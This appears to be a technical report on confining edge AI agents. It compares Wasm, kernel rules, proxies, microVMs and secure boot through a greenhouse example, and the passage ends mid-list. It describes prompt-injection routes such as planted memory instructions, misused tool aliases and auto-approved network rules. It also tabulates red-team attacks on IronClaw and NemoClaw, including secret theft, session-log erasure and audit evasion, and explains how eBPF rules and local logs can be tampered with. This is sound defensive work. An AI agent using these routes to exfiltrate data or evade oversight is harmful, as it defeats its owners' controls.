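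The function that lets one tool call another needs as much care as web access. A log reader with no network rights can still send data out if it can call an uploader. IronClaw lets a tool call only the tools that the host has given it an alias for, so the protection depends on which aliases the host provides.

The agent loop, the connection to the model and the secret store are outside Wasm. Shell commands run in a separate Docker container. Pirch and colleagues note that tools called through Model Context Protocol servers also run outside Wasm. An attacker who hijacks the loop with a prompt injection therefore doesn't need to escape a tool's Wasm sandbox if a route outside it can do the same job.

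### Confining the whole agent

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs an entire OpenClaw agent, including its loop, memory, tools and generated code, in one container sandboxed with Landlock, seccomp and restricted network access. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the agent can write only to its own folder and a temporary folder. Any program it starts, including a shell or a downloaded tool, has the same limits.

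The credentials and the model stay outside the sandbox, along with a proxy that handles the agent's network traffic. The agent receives placeholders instead of real keys. When it sends a request to an approved service, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. A hijacked script that prints every setting it can find gets only placeholders. However, it can still send a harmful request to an approved service, and the proxy will add the key.

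The proxy and Docker run outside the NemoClaw sandbox. An attacker who takes over the proxy gets the keys, and one who controls Docker can start a container with access to the whole machine. The agent and its scripts share the sandbox, so a hijacked script can change files that the agent will later rely on. On the greenhouse board, it could plant an instruction in the agent's memory that takes effect in the next morning's run.

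### How IronClaw and NemoClaw withstood attack

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on each agent, mostly with default settings, and made up to three attempts at each attack. Seven succeeded against IronClaw and eleven against NemoClaw. These totals overstate IronClaw's relative strength because four of the attacks did not apply to it. Of the twelve that applied to both agents, seven succeeded against each.

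| Result | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Both agents resisted | Change the agent's program; read a secret from its environment variables; read a secret from the user's home folder |
| Only IronClaw resisted | Run a command planted in a file; extract the agent's built-in instructions |
| Only NemoClaw resisted | Change the agent's configuration; fetch an arbitrary web address |
| Neither resisted | Read another user's secret; alter it; list other users; message a stranger; erase session logs |
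| Succeeded against NemoClaw, did not apply to IronClaw | Download and run a program; read another skill's data; overwrite memory; evade the security audit |

IronClaw limits its Wasm tools to approved web addresses, but the agent as a whole still fetched an arbitrary one. NemoClaw blocked that request because its network rule covers the whole agent. However, a boundary around the agent doesn't protect its users from each other, and neither design separates their sessions, so both agents revealed one user's secret to another.

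The tests used Qwen3.5, an open model, and servers with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Pirch and colleagues repeated the IronClaw attacks with two Gemini models and GPT-5.5. The only difference was that GPT-5.5 withheld the other user's secret. This suggests that most weaknesses came from the agent's design, though the exact counts would change with another version or configuration.

For the greenhouse, the results favour using both boundaries, with Wasm around each script and kernel rules around the agent that runs it. The script then can't reach the agent's memory, and the agent can't use an unconfined tool to get around the network rule.

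### Why Anthropic moved Cowork's loop out of its virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. In the first version, the whole agent loop ran inside a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user chose and a settings folder, while login details stayed in the host's password store.

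In this design, no program outside the virtual machine was allowed to run a command unconfined. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has such a program, and an injected prompt or a careless approval can lead that program to run a command outside the sandbox.

The drawback was that if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now respond when the machine fails, and the machine still limits which files and network addresses the executed code can reach.

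The change gave up some protection, though Anthropic describes the effect on security as minimal. The loop handles untrusted text, and a flaw in it could now give an attacker a foothold on the host instead of inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic also moved local Model Context Protocol servers to the host, which may matter more. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, broke when it updated, and couldn't work with host programs such as databases. They now run like any other software the user installs, without the virtual machine's limits, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

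The greenhouse owner can get much of the same reliability while still confining the loop with kernel rules. The loop runs outside the Wasm sandbox, so it can report a script that fails to start.

### Why the model usually stays outside Wasm

A program normally reaches a graphics or neural processor through a kernel driver and a library from the chip's maker. A Wasm guest can't call the driver directly, because it can use only the functions the host supplies.

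The host could pass the guest's calls through to the accelerator's driver, but this would expose a large body of kernel code to the guest. The accelerator would also read and write memory without going through the Wasm runtime's bounds checks. A safer option is a host function that accepts the model's input and returns its output, as in wasi-nn, a WASI proposal for running models. The guest then never touches the driver, but the model runs in the host, outside Wasm. A small model can run inside Wasm on the CPU, without the accelerator.

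Running the model outside the WebAssembly sandbox weakens security little, because the model only produces text. The model server still needs limits because it parses large files and untrusted input, and its code can have flaws. On the greenhouse board, the server runs under its own account. Kernel rules let it read the model file, use the accelerator if there is one, and answer requests from the agent, but stop it from opening outside connections.

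NVIDIA's OpenShell, which provides the sandbox for NemoClaw, also keeps the model outside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the agent sends model requests to a fixed internal address. A proxy removes any credentials in the request, adds the real ones, and forwards the request to the model, which can run on a remote service or a local graphics processor. NVIDIA claims that the agent never sees the address or key of the local model server, so a prompt injection cannot reveal them.

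### The complete greenhouse design

In the greenhouse, a Wasm module processes sensor data before the agent reads it. Azure IoT Operations, a Microsoft service, also uses Wasm modules to filter and convert sensor data at the edge, though without AI. In an example from Microsoft's *WebAssembly Data Processing at the Edge with Azure IoT Operations* (2026), a module passes on temperature readings between two bounds and discards the rest. That would not be enough for the greenhouse, because accepted messages pass through unchanged, including any hostile sentence next to a valid temperature. The greenhouse's module instead builds a new message from the sensor's number, the time and the reading. This removes the free text in which an attacker could hide an instruction, though a sensor can still report a false reading.

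**Scripts run in Wasm.** Each script keeps the sandbox described earlier, with read-only logs, no network access and a single number as its result.

**The agent process runs under kernel rules.** It has an ordinary account and can read its program, its schedule and the logs, but it can write only to its memory and a scratch folder. Its network rule used to allow connections to the broker and the upload site, but now allows only the model server and the proxy, both on the same board. Any program the agent starts, including a shell, has the same limits.

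**A proxy holds the credentials.** It runs under a separate account, and kernel rules prevent the agent from reading the proxy's files or memory. The proxy accepts two kinds of request. For the daily summary, it takes a fixed set of numbers, writes the text itself, and uploads it to one address. For watering, it takes a valve number and a duration, adds the broker login, and publishes the command on the valve channel. The broker does not let this login publish on any other channel.

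The proxy should contain as little new code as possible. Anthropic found that established sandboxing software held up across its products, and that the flaws were in the components it had built around that software. The owner can use the broker's own permission settings and an existing web proxy, and write only the code that checks the numbers.

**A separate microcontroller with fixed rules and no AI operates the valves.** For example, it might reject any opening longer than five minutes, more than 20 minutes of water per bed each day, or watering at night. Each command specifies a valve and a duration, and the controller closes the valve itself, so a crash on the board can't leave the water running. Each command also has a unique number, so if the proxy loses the controller's reply and resends the command, the controller doesn't water the bed twice. If no command arrives for a day, the controller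 follows a basic schedule.

Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent through a false entry in its memory. Scripts the agent generates still can't open the credentials file. If the agent starts a shell and tries to contact an outside server, the kernel denies the connection. If it puts stolen text in the summary, the proxy, which accepts only numbers, rejects the request. The controller rejects a request for four hours of water, but it still opens the valve if the agent requests four minutes at ten in the morning.

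| Asset | Layer that protects it | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials file | The proxy's separate account and kernel rules | Use the logins for requests the proxy accepts |
| Sensor logs | Read-only access in Wasm and in the kernel | Misreport what they contain |
| Irrigation valves | The valve controller | Water at a poor time, within the limits |
| Other devices on the broker | The broker's permissions for the proxy's login | Nothing through that login |
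| Internet access | Kernel rules for the agent, then the proxy's single address | Send permitted numbers to the upload site |
| Daily summary | The proxy's fixed format | Report false figures |
| Other machines on the local network | Kernel rules | Reach the broker indirectly, through the proxy |
| The agent's program and schedule | Read-only access in the kernel | Ignore the schedule |
| The agent's memory | Wasm, which hides it from scripts | Write false notes to its own memory |
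| Operating system and other programs | An ordinary account, Landlock and seccomp | Try to exploit a kernel flaw |
| Processor time, memory and storage | Wasm limits for scripts; control groups and a storage quota for the agent | Use its full allowance |

### When layers share a cause of failure

Stacked layers are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an attacker has to get past two layers, and over a year one has a 1% chance of failing and the other 5%. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is

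0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

Now suppose there is also a 0.5% chance of a flaw that defeats both layers at once. The total becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0055, or 0.55%.

The shared flaw makes a complete failure about eleven times as likely. If the same flaw also defeated a third layer with a 10% chance of failing, adding that layer would reduce the total chance of failure only from 0.55% to about 0.50%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce the total to about 0.30% with only the original two layers.

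On the greenhouse board, eBPF rules, Landlock and seccomp all depend on the same Linux kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel can switch off all three and read the proxy's passwords. Combining them still helps because one set of rules may cover a folder the owner forgot in another, and seccomp can block the system call needed to exploit a kernel flaw.

The Wasm runtime is separate code, so a script has to exploit a flaw in it before it can attack the kernel directly. But an attacker who gets into the kernel another way, such as through an exposed network service, can bypass Wasm.

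The valve controller has its own chip and software. An attacker who controls the board's kernel can send it commands with the stolen login, but can't keep the valve open for more than five minutes at a time. This protection depends on maintaining the controller separately from the board. If the board can install new software on the controller, one attack can compromise both. The protection also fails if an owner mistakenly enters 50 minutes instead of five in the settings for both the proxy and the controller.

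### OpenShell as a shipped layered design

OpenShell is an open-source system for running agents in sandboxes. Red Hat, which sells Linux and cloud software, includes it in OpenShift AI 3.5 as a Developer Preview, an early release for testing. Red Hat describes five layers:

- Landlock, seccomp and a separate network environment limit the agent in the kernel.
- A policy engine checks each connection and can also check the method and path of a web request.
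- Content filters inspect the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls.
- A testing tool tries known attacks before the agent goes into use, and repeats them after changes.
- Signed software images let a team verify where its software came from.

The last two layers work mainly before the agent runs, so an attacker on a running system faces the first three. Red Hat calls the kernel controls in the first layer "independent", but they share a kernel, so they have the common cause of failure described above. Red Hat also claims that a manipulated agent can't bypass kernel controls. That is true if the agent only makes ordinary requests, but a hijacked agent can also run code that exploits a kernel flaw.

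According to NVIDIA's developer guide, OpenShell can run each sandbox in a microVM instead of a container. This reduces this shared risk because a flaw that defeated both Landlock and seccomp would not by itself expose the host.

A supervisor program starts the agent with reduced rights and sends its network traffic through a proxy. The proxy identifies the program that opened each connection and reports the program, destination and port to the policy engine. NVIDIA states that the file and process rules stay fixed after the sandbox starts, while the owner can change network rules during a run.

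An OpenShell agent can also request new network access. When the policy blocks a connection, the agent receives a message that identifies the missing rule and explains how to propose one. A developer outside the sandbox then accepts or rejects the proposal. In an optional automatic mode, OpenShell accepts a proposal without human review if it passes four checks and raises no security warnings. As Red Hat describes them, one check looks for access to special internal addresses, and the other three look for new ways to use credentials. None of the four tests whether a new address could receive stolen data, so a hijacked agent might gain access to an attacker's server that needs no login, unless a separate warning stopped it.

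Red Hat's version needs an OpenShift cluster, which is far more than one greenhouse requires. OpenShell can also run on a single machine, and NVIDIA publishes its gateway, the program that manages the sandboxes, for 64-bit Arm. But the Linux installer does not support systems built on musl, a compact C library common on embedded devices. If the greenhouse owner installs OpenShell, the automatic mode should stay off, because the agent's jobs never need a new address and any request for one is a sign of a fault or an attack.

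## What do the layers cost on edge hardware?

The greenhouse design starts a fresh Wasm interpreter for each script and restricts the agent with kernel rules. Both use time and memory on a board that also has to run a language model. This overhead determines how often the agent software can start a clean sandbox and whether the board can also run a stronger boundary, such as a microVM.

### A time budget for 20 tool calls

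Suppose a task needs 20 tool calls and the model takes 2 seconds of inference for each, or 40 seconds in total. If the agent software starts a new container for every call, and each start takes 300 milliseconds, the containers add 6 seconds, or 15%. If it instead starts a Wasm module for every call, and each start takes 1 millisecond, the modules add 0.02 seconds, or 0.05%.

These figures are illustrative, and a small board would often need longer for inference. At the 9 tokens a second that Raspberry Pi reports for Gemma 4 E2B on its Pi 5, the model takes almost 7 seconds to write a 60-token tool call. Twenty such calls take more than two minutes, and the same container starts add less than 5% to that time.

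The main benefit of a fast start is that the agent software can discard the sandbox after every script. The owner could instead start one container and keep it for the whole task, which would add only 0.3 seconds, but a hijacked script could then leave an altered file or a background process that would still be there when the next script runs.

### What a start time includes

Published start times differ widely, partly because they cover different steps. Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, list approximate times of 300 milliseconds for Docker, 200 for gVisor, 100 for Firecracker and 6 for Sandlock. Firecracker is a minimal program for running microVMs, and Amazon uses it to run cloud customers' code.

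*Empirical Analysis of Cloud-Edge Infrastructure Complexity* (Lertpongrujikorn, Nguyen and Amini Salehi, 2026) repeats a common claim that Wasm starts in microseconds and containers in hundreds of milliseconds. The paper cites earlier work for these figures, and its own study consisted of interviews. Starting in microseconds is plausible if the runtime has already compiled and loaded a module and only has to create another copy of it.

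*WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports times that include compilation, measured on a laptop-class AMD processor. Wasmtime took an average of 5.6 milliseconds to prepare a program that only returned its input, 16.9 for one that calculated a fractal, and 188 for an image filter. The filter took longest because Wasmtime also had to compile a large image library. Firecracker took 94 to 96 milliseconds for all three programs, or about 30 if the virtual machine's network and other parts were ready in advance.

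Each microVM contained a unikernel, which combines one program with only the operating system parts it needs. Once running, the programs were faster in Firecracker. Including startup, the fractal took 179 milliseconds in Wasmtime and 245 in Firecracker, while the image filter took 337 milliseconds in Wasmtime and 198 in Firecracker. Wasmtime can save its compiled code, so later starts can skip compilation.

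Measurements on Arm boards show a much smaller advantage for Wasm. *Lumos* (Marcelino, Krennmair and colleagues, 2025) compared eight small Rust programs in containers and in WasmEdge, another Wasm runtime, on two Raspberry Pi 5 and two Raspberry Pi 4 boards. When a program was not already running, precompiled Wasm answered the first request at most 16% faster than a container. Both times included scheduling and image loading by the software that managed the four boards. The greenhouse agent avoids most of those steps because it loads its runtime as a library.

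A management system designed for Wasm can preserve more of the startup advantage. *Kirin* (2026) describes one that started about 720 services in 60 seconds, compared with 180 for Docker. The Wasm system averaged one start every 83 milliseconds, which is still far slower than the microseconds commonly claimed.

Wasm's smaller files are a clearer benefit on a slow connection. Marcelino and colleagues' container images averaged over 80 MB, while their precompiled Wasm images took 2.5 to 3.9 MB. Over a mobile link of one megabit a second, an 80 MB image would take almost 11 minutes to reach the greenhouse, and a 3 MB module would take 24 seconds.

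### Why interpreted code is slower than compiled code

Suppose a script adds two numbers. Compiled code can do this with one machine instruction. An interpreter has to read the next Wasm instruction from memory, jump to the part of its own program that handles it, fetch the two numbers, add them, store the result and move to the next instruction. The addition itself takes no longer, but the interpreter repeats the surrounding work for every instruction, including on each pass through a loop.

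Just-in-time compilation translates the module into machine code on the device, either when the runtime loads it or while it runs. Compiling takes time and memory, but the compiled code runs at close to native speed. This suits a program that runs long enough for the faster code to save more time than compilation takes.

Ahead-of-time compilation translates the program before it is needed, often on another machine. The program then starts and runs quickly, but the compiled file works on only one type of processor.

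On the Raspberry Pi boards, precompiled Wasm programs that were already running took up to 1.1 times as long as containers. Interpreted Wasm took up to 30 times as long for calculation and 55 times as long for data processing. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) reports a similarly wide range from earlier studies of microcontrollers, where Wasm took between 1.14 and 36.15 times as long as native code.

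Even when Wasm is compiled ahead of time, moving data into and out of the sandbox takes time. Marcelino and colleagues found that input, output and data conversion took up to twice as long with precompiled Wasm as in containers. *Roadrunner* (2025) reports that Wasm functions ran faster than their Docker versions when they did not need WASI, but that WASI increased their running time. These delays would be small for a greenhouse script that reads one small log, but could be larger for one that processes camera images.

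### Comparing the layers on Linux

gVisor's user-space kernel slows programs mainly when they use files or the network. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents that run under gVisor in the cloud. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence took 20–40% longer. Model inference took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the extra connection time made little difference.

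gVisor also lacks some Linux system calls, so it runs fewer programs than Docker, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025). The same paper reports that Kata Containers, which place each container in a virtual machine, start more slowly than Docker and use more resources. Firecracker can nevertheless start faster than Docker, because a simple microVM may skip the work of assembling a container's file layers and network.

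The table's Raspberry Pi figures come from Marcelino and colleagues, the laptop figures from Fiasco and colleagues, and the workstation figures from Wang and Zheng. The gVisor speed figure comes from a cloud service, and none of the start times come from an Arm board. For the speed of kernel rules, the table uses ActPlane's overhead, measured on a desktop processor.

| | Wasm | Kernel rules | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
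|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start time | 5.6–188 ms with compilation (x86 laptop chip, 2025) | About 6 ms for Sandlock (x86 workstation, 2026); loaded eBPF rules need no start | About 300 ms (x86 workstation, 2026) | About 200 ms (x86 workstation, 2026) | 94–96 ms, or about 30 ms if prepared (x86 laptop chip, 2025) |
| Memory | 5–16 MB precompiled, up to 42 MB interpreted (Raspberry Pi 4 and 5, 2025) | Small tables and filters, plus any supervisor | Under 1 MB for the program, without the container manager (Raspberry Pi 4 and 5, 2025) | The program and a user-space kernel | The program, a second kernel and reserved memory |
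| Running speed | Precompiled: up to 1.1 times a container's time; interpreted: up to 55 times (Raspberry Pi 4 and 5, 2025) | 1.9–8.4% slower with ActPlane (x86 desktop, 2026) | Close to an ordinary process | File reads 20–40% slower (cloud server, 2026) | 7% less time than Wasm for a fractal, 32% less for an image filter (x86 laptop chip, 2025) |
| Hardware and kernel | Almost any processor; Linux optional | Recent Linux with the right options | Linux with container support | Linux on a supported 64-bit processor | Virtualization support in the processor and kernel |
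| Software compatibility | Programs compiled for Wasm, or scripts in a Wasm interpreter | Existing Linux programs | Most Linux programs | Many Linux programs, with some system calls missing | Most Linux programs with a full guest system; fewer with a unikernel |
| Trusted computing base | Runtime, host functions and host kernel | The whole host kernel and the software that sets the rules | The whole host kernel and the container manager | gVisor and the host kernel functions it uses | Virtual machine software and the host kernel that supports it |

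The container memory figure is surprisingly low for a program that answers web requests. Marcelino and colleagues conclude that Wasm used up to 40 times as much memory as containers, but that ratio may partly reflect how their tool assigned memory to processes. The measurements still show that Wasm can use more memory than a container. A container runs an ordinary process on the existing kernel, while each Wasm program in this test also needed a runtime.

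The table also shows why a microVM uses more resources than its start time suggests. It requires trusting less of the host's code than a container does, but it needs a second kernel and its own share of the board's memory.

### Why memory can matter more than start time

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs

7,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 3.5 billion bytes,

or 3.5 GB. On a board with 4 GB, this leaves about 0.5 GB for the operating system, the agent software, the model's working memory and every sandbox. A script capped at 16 MiB may fit. A microVM with 256 MB would take half of what remains.

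If the board runs out of memory, Linux may kill a process, possibly the model server, or it may remove part of the model file from memory and reread it from storage when needed. A typical model uses nearly all its parameters to produce each token. Suppose a sandbox displaces 200 MB of them and the storage card reads 100 MB a second. Rereading them adds 2 seconds to every token, or two minutes to a tool call of 60 tokens. In the earlier example, starting a container for each of the 20 calls added 6 seconds to the whole task.

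*TenonAgent* (2026) shows how memory limits can stop agents from finishing. It describes a system for sharing a host's memory among more agents than fit in it at once. In tests with Firecracker and memory limits of 8, 12 and 16 GB, a simpler method named Eager completed only 20–70% of attempts because microVMs competed for memory and some ran out. These hosts ran batches of agents, so the failure rates do not apply to a board that runs a single agent.

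An agent's memory use also changes quickly. *ParaCell* (2026) reports that memory use rose and fell in bursts when measured every second while Anthropic's coding agent worked on software tasks. A limit set for the peak wastes memory the rest of the time, and a lower limit can make the task fail. Virtual machines often manage memory in large blocks for speed, which makes it harder to give each one only what it needs at any moment.

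The greenhouse board can avoid most of this by running one script at a time and freeing each script's memory when it finishes. The owner should test the board with the model loaded and the largest expected log, since a sandbox that works on an idle board may fail once the model needs its full memory.

### Wasm on microcontrollers

Microcontrollers do not run Linux, so they cannot use seccomp, Landlock, ordinary containers or Firecracker. They can run a small Wasm interpreter under a simpler operating system. *WebAssembly on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (Has, Ben Abdesslem and Xiong, 2025) compares such interpreters with native C on the Raspberry Pi Pico, the ESP32-C6 and the nRF5340. The study used wasm3, a compact interpreter, on the first two boards and WAMR, which has more features, on all three. Both runtimes interpreted the code without compiling it.

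The tests sorted lists of 100 and 1,000 integers and calculated a checksum, a short number used to detect data errors. On the ESP32-C6, native C sorted 100 integers in 0.58 milliseconds and wasm3 took 6.4, about 11 times as long. On the Pico, native C took 0.61 milliseconds and WAMR took 29.5, about 48 times as long.

Memory use also depended on the runtime. For the same sorting program, wasm3 used about 134 KB on the Pico and 156 KB on the ESP32-C6. WAMR used about twice as much on the Pico (279 KB) and about three times as much on the ESP32-C6 (480 KB), and it used 298 KB on the nRF5340. These totals include permanent storage as well as working memory. Has and colleagues measured them differently on each board, so comparing runtimes on the same board is more reliable than comparing boards.

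On the Pico, each sort used 0.06 millijoules in native C and 3.11 in wasm3, about 52 times as much. On the ESP32-C6, each sort used 0.1 millijoules in C, 1.12 in wasm3 and 2.96 in WAMR. On the nRF5340, it used 0.1 in C and 2.82 in WAMR.

Despite the large ratios, a sensor that runs one short calculation every ten minutes uses little energy on computation. At 3.11 millijoules each, 144 calculations a day use about 164 joules a year. Two AA batteries hold about 25,000 joules, so a year of calculations would use less than 1% of their energy, although the board's radio and sleep current would use more. The slowdown would matter much more for continuous signal processing.

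Newer runtimes are faster, but still need a sizeable microcontroller. *treVM* (Lavandier, Buil and colleagues, 2026) compared five runtimes on four boards, including the Pico 2 W. On that board, WAMR's basic interpreter scored 6.6 on a processor benchmark, while Wasmtime scored 18.6 without SIMD support, which lets one instruction process several values.

Wasmtime used Pulley, an interpreter for a format that is faster to interpret than Wasm. A tool translates the Wasm module into this format, which takes more space than Wasm but works on several types of processor. Lavandier and colleagues rejected native ahead-of-time compilation because it would tie each program to one type of processor. They also note that a device must accept Pulley code only from a trusted translator, since invalid code could break the sandbox.

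Lavandier and colleagues' system lets someone replace a small Wasm program over the network without replacing the rest of the device's software. On an nRF52840 board, a minimal network server used 208 KB of permanent storage and 29 KB of working memory. Adding the simplest Wasm program raised these to 560 KB and 60 KB. A program that stayed on the device and read a sensor raised them to 626 KB and 130 KB. Each Wasm program had 32 KiB of linear memory, half of Wasm's usual minimum, and they expect 16 KiB to be enough for programs this simple.

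### Femto-Containers: eBPF without Linux

*Femto-Containers* (Zandberg, Baccelli and colleagues, 2022) describes a sandbox that works with far less memory. It uses eBPF's instruction format to confine small programs under RIOT, an operating system for microcontrollers. The eBPF program is the untrusted code, and an interpreter keeps it inside its limits, whereas on Linux a trusted eBPF program enforces rules on other software.

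Before the first run, a checker confirms that the program uses only valid registers and that every jump lands inside the program. During the run, the interpreter checks each memory access against a list of permitted regions. For example, a program that inspects network messages might be allowed to read a message but not change it, and the interpreter stops the program if it tries to make a change. The program has 512 bytes of stack memory and can reach hardware only through functions RIOT provides.

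The interpreter also limits running time. If it allows a program N_i instructions and N_b branches, the program can execute at most N_i × N_b instructions, or 5,000 with limits of 100 and 50.

Zandberg and colleagues compared several program formats on a 64 MHz Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller. Each program calculated a checksum for 360 bytes of data. The table gives the memory each runtime needs, excluding RIOT.

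| Format or runtime | Permanent storage | Working memory | Start time | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native C | None | None | None | 0.027 ms |
| eBPF | 4.4 KiB | 0.6 KiB | 0.001 ms | 2.133 ms |
| Wasm in wasm3 | 64 KiB | 85 KiB | 17.096 ms | 0.980 ms |
| JavaScript | 121 KiB | 18 KiB | 5.589 ms | 14.726 ms |
| MicroPython | 101 KiB | 8.2 KiB | 21.907 ms | 16.325 ms |

Wasm ran the checksum about twice as fast as eBPF, but eBPF finished much sooner when startup time was included. Wasm needed over 140 times as much working memory, largely because its standard page size is 64 KiB. Smaller pages would reduce the difference, but Wasm would still need more memory than eBPF.

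In the table, MicroPython took about 600 times as long as native C, and interpreted Wasm took about 36 times as long. If an interpreted Wasm runtime ran MicroPython, the slowdowns might roughly multiply, and the checksum could take more than half a second. The greenhouse board should therefore run its MicroPython scripts on a precompiled copy of the MicroPython interpreter.

A small runtime is also easier to verify. Zandberg and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify about 500 lines of C code for the checker and interpreter. They proved that a confined program cannot reach memory outside its permitted regions or make the interpreter perform an undefined operation. The verified version runs more slowly than the original. The proof does not cover the functions that RIOT offers, and it does not protect memory that was included in the list of permitted regions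 by mistake.

The greenhouse's valve controller could run a watering formula that changes with the season in a Femto-Container. The formula could read soil moisture and request a watering time, while the controller's permanent software enforced the five-minute limit. A Femto-Container is too small to run a language model or an ordinary Python script, but the controller doesn't need either.

### What small models get wrong

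The memory left after loading a model depends on the model the owner chooses, and a larger one does not always perform better. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026) tested Qwen, Phi and Mistral models as agents. Each agent had up to 12 steps to find the cause of a problem, using tools to search records and compare possible causes. The test included 25 tasks about unexpected cloud costs and 35 about faults in computer systems.

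Three versions of Qwen Coder, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, tied for the best score, with correct answers in 33.9% of tasks. The smallest took 1.45 seconds per task and the largest 6.22. At 4 bits per parameter, the smallest would need about 3.5 GB of memory and the largest about 16 GB. For these tasks, choosing the smallest model over the largest would free far more memory than a typical sandbox uses.

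Task type mattered more than model size. The best models in each family found the cause of 56–63% of cost problems but only about 6–10% of system faults, which required combining several kinds of evidence.

Wang and Woisetschläger ran the models on a powerful NVIDIA workstation GPU, so their times do not show how fast the models would run on a gateway. They gave every model the same instructions, and some models might have done better with instructions written for them. They tested the models on IT problems, and a greenhouse agent with a few fixed jobs should make fewer mistakes.

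The Qwen and Phi model families failed in different ways. About 90% of Qwen's failures were wrong answers after the agent had completed its steps. On system faults, 64.9% of Phi's failures involved both tool errors and reaching the step limit. Tool errors are easier to notice than wrong answers, which look like normal results. When a tool error occurs, the agent software can stop the task and switch to a basic watering schedule.

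A sandbox is more valuable for a model that makes more errors, if those errors lead to actions outside the agent's job. If one model tries to open a forbidden file once in 1,000 tasks and another once in 50, the same file rule prevents 20 times as many incidents with the second model, with no added overhead. The benchmark did not measure how often errors led to forbidden actions, so its failure rates cannot be used in this calculation.

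Confinement helps much less when a wrong answer leads to a permitted action, such as watering the wrong bed. If the model is less accurate, the owner should also set tighter limits on each permitted action, such as a shorter maximum watering time.

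## Who enforces the limits when a device is offline or in someone else's hands?

The greenhouse's Wasm runtime and kernel rules restrict the agent only while the board runs the software the owner installed. Anyone with administrator rights could replace the runtime with a copy that skips the bounds checks. Scripts would run as before and could not detect the change.

eBPF rules are just as easy to remove. bpftool, the standard command-line program for managing eBPF, can detach a program from its hook or change the contents of a map. Elastic's *BPF Program Tampering via bpftool* (2026), a detection rule from a security software company, looks for exactly these commands. While the greenhouse board is offline, though, nobody would receive the alert. openSUSE Hack Week's *ebpf resource isolation using tetragon* proposes using Tetragon, another eBPF security tool, to block changes to eBPF maps.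 That would stop some administrators' commands, but an attacker who controls the kernel can remove Tetragon's rules too.

Linux has also begun to check where eBPF programs come from. *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* (Alden, 2025) reports that Linux 6.18 accepted patches meant to let a system load only approved programs. An eBPF program's instructions have to change to fit the running kernel, so a signature on the original no longer matches. According to the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation/bpf*, developers therefore sign a small loader program that makes the changes. Borkmann's notes to a later patch, *bpf*, state that the signature check leaves unsigned programs unaffected, so the owner needs a separate rule to refuse them. Even then, the signature controls only what enters the kernel, and an administrator can still detach a signed rule.

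### Secure boot, signed rules and local logs

Suppose a visitor opens the greenhouse cabinet, removes the board's storage card and puts it in a laptop. The board's kernel isn't running, so none of its rules apply. The visitor can copy the credentials file, replace the Wasm runtime and put the card back.

Secure boot protects against replaced software. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn et al., 2026) describes it as a chain that begins in read-only memory on the processor chip. The code there uses keys held in write-once fuses to check the next startup program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on, so a changed kernel never starts. The chain must also cover the Wasm runtime and the rule files, or someone with the device can change those without touching the kernel.

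Secure boot checks software only as it starts. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running language models securely on phones, assumes that secure boot delivers a sound kernel but that an attacker may later take over the kernel through a bug. An offline board is more exposed to this because it misses security updates. Secure boot also doesn't hide the credentials file, but encrypting the card does, as long as the key stays inside the processor chip.

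A signed policy lets the board accept new rules without contacting anyone. The owner signs the policy on a laptop and brings it on a memory stick, and the board checks the signature with a public key it already holds. An attacker who can't forge a policy can still reinstall an old one. For example, version 9 might allow uploads to a site the owner has since abandoned, and its signature would still be valid. The board therefore needs a version counter that only goes up, stored where an attacker can't reset it by restoring an old copy of the board's memory card.

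An offline board also can't receive notice that the owner has withdrawn a permission. The owner can give permissions an expiry date, but then a long outage stops legitimate work, and the date is only as reliable as the board's clock. For the greenhouse, it makes sense to let the upload permission expire but allow basic watering to continue.

A local log records the agent's actions until the connection returns. To make deletions visible, the board can store a hash with each entry, which is a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous hash. If someone deletes entry 30, the hash of entry 31 no longer matches. An attacker who controls the board can recalculate every hash from entry 30 onward, so the owner needs a recent hash stored elsewhere for comparison. No new hash leaves the board during an outage, so the attacker can rewrite everything logged since the last upload. As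 a partial check, the owner can compare the log with the count kept by the greenhouse's valve controller. Something is wrong if the controller has counted 14 openings and the log lists 12.

| Measure | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Changed software at startup | A kernel taken over later; copying the card |
| Encrypted storage | Reading a removed card | Attacks on the running board |
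| Signed rules | Altered or invented rules | Reuse of an old version, without a counter |
| Local log | Losing the record in an outage | Rewriting entries that nobody has copied |

### A home run by three agents

In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these problems in a home-automation system they used every day. Its three OpenClaw agents ran on separate machines and communicated over a private network through an MQTT broker.

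| Machine | Model | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Mac mini M4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Coordinates the agents; also runs the broker |
| Moto G35 phone | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mobile agent |
| Intel NUC, a small PC | GPT-5.2 | Controls the home's devices through Home Assistant |

The devices were five lights, three smart switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone. Zhan and colleagues considered attackers with network access, attackers holding one of the machines, and a rogue agent inside the system. They left out prompt injection and malicious software packages, and identified five attack surfaces:

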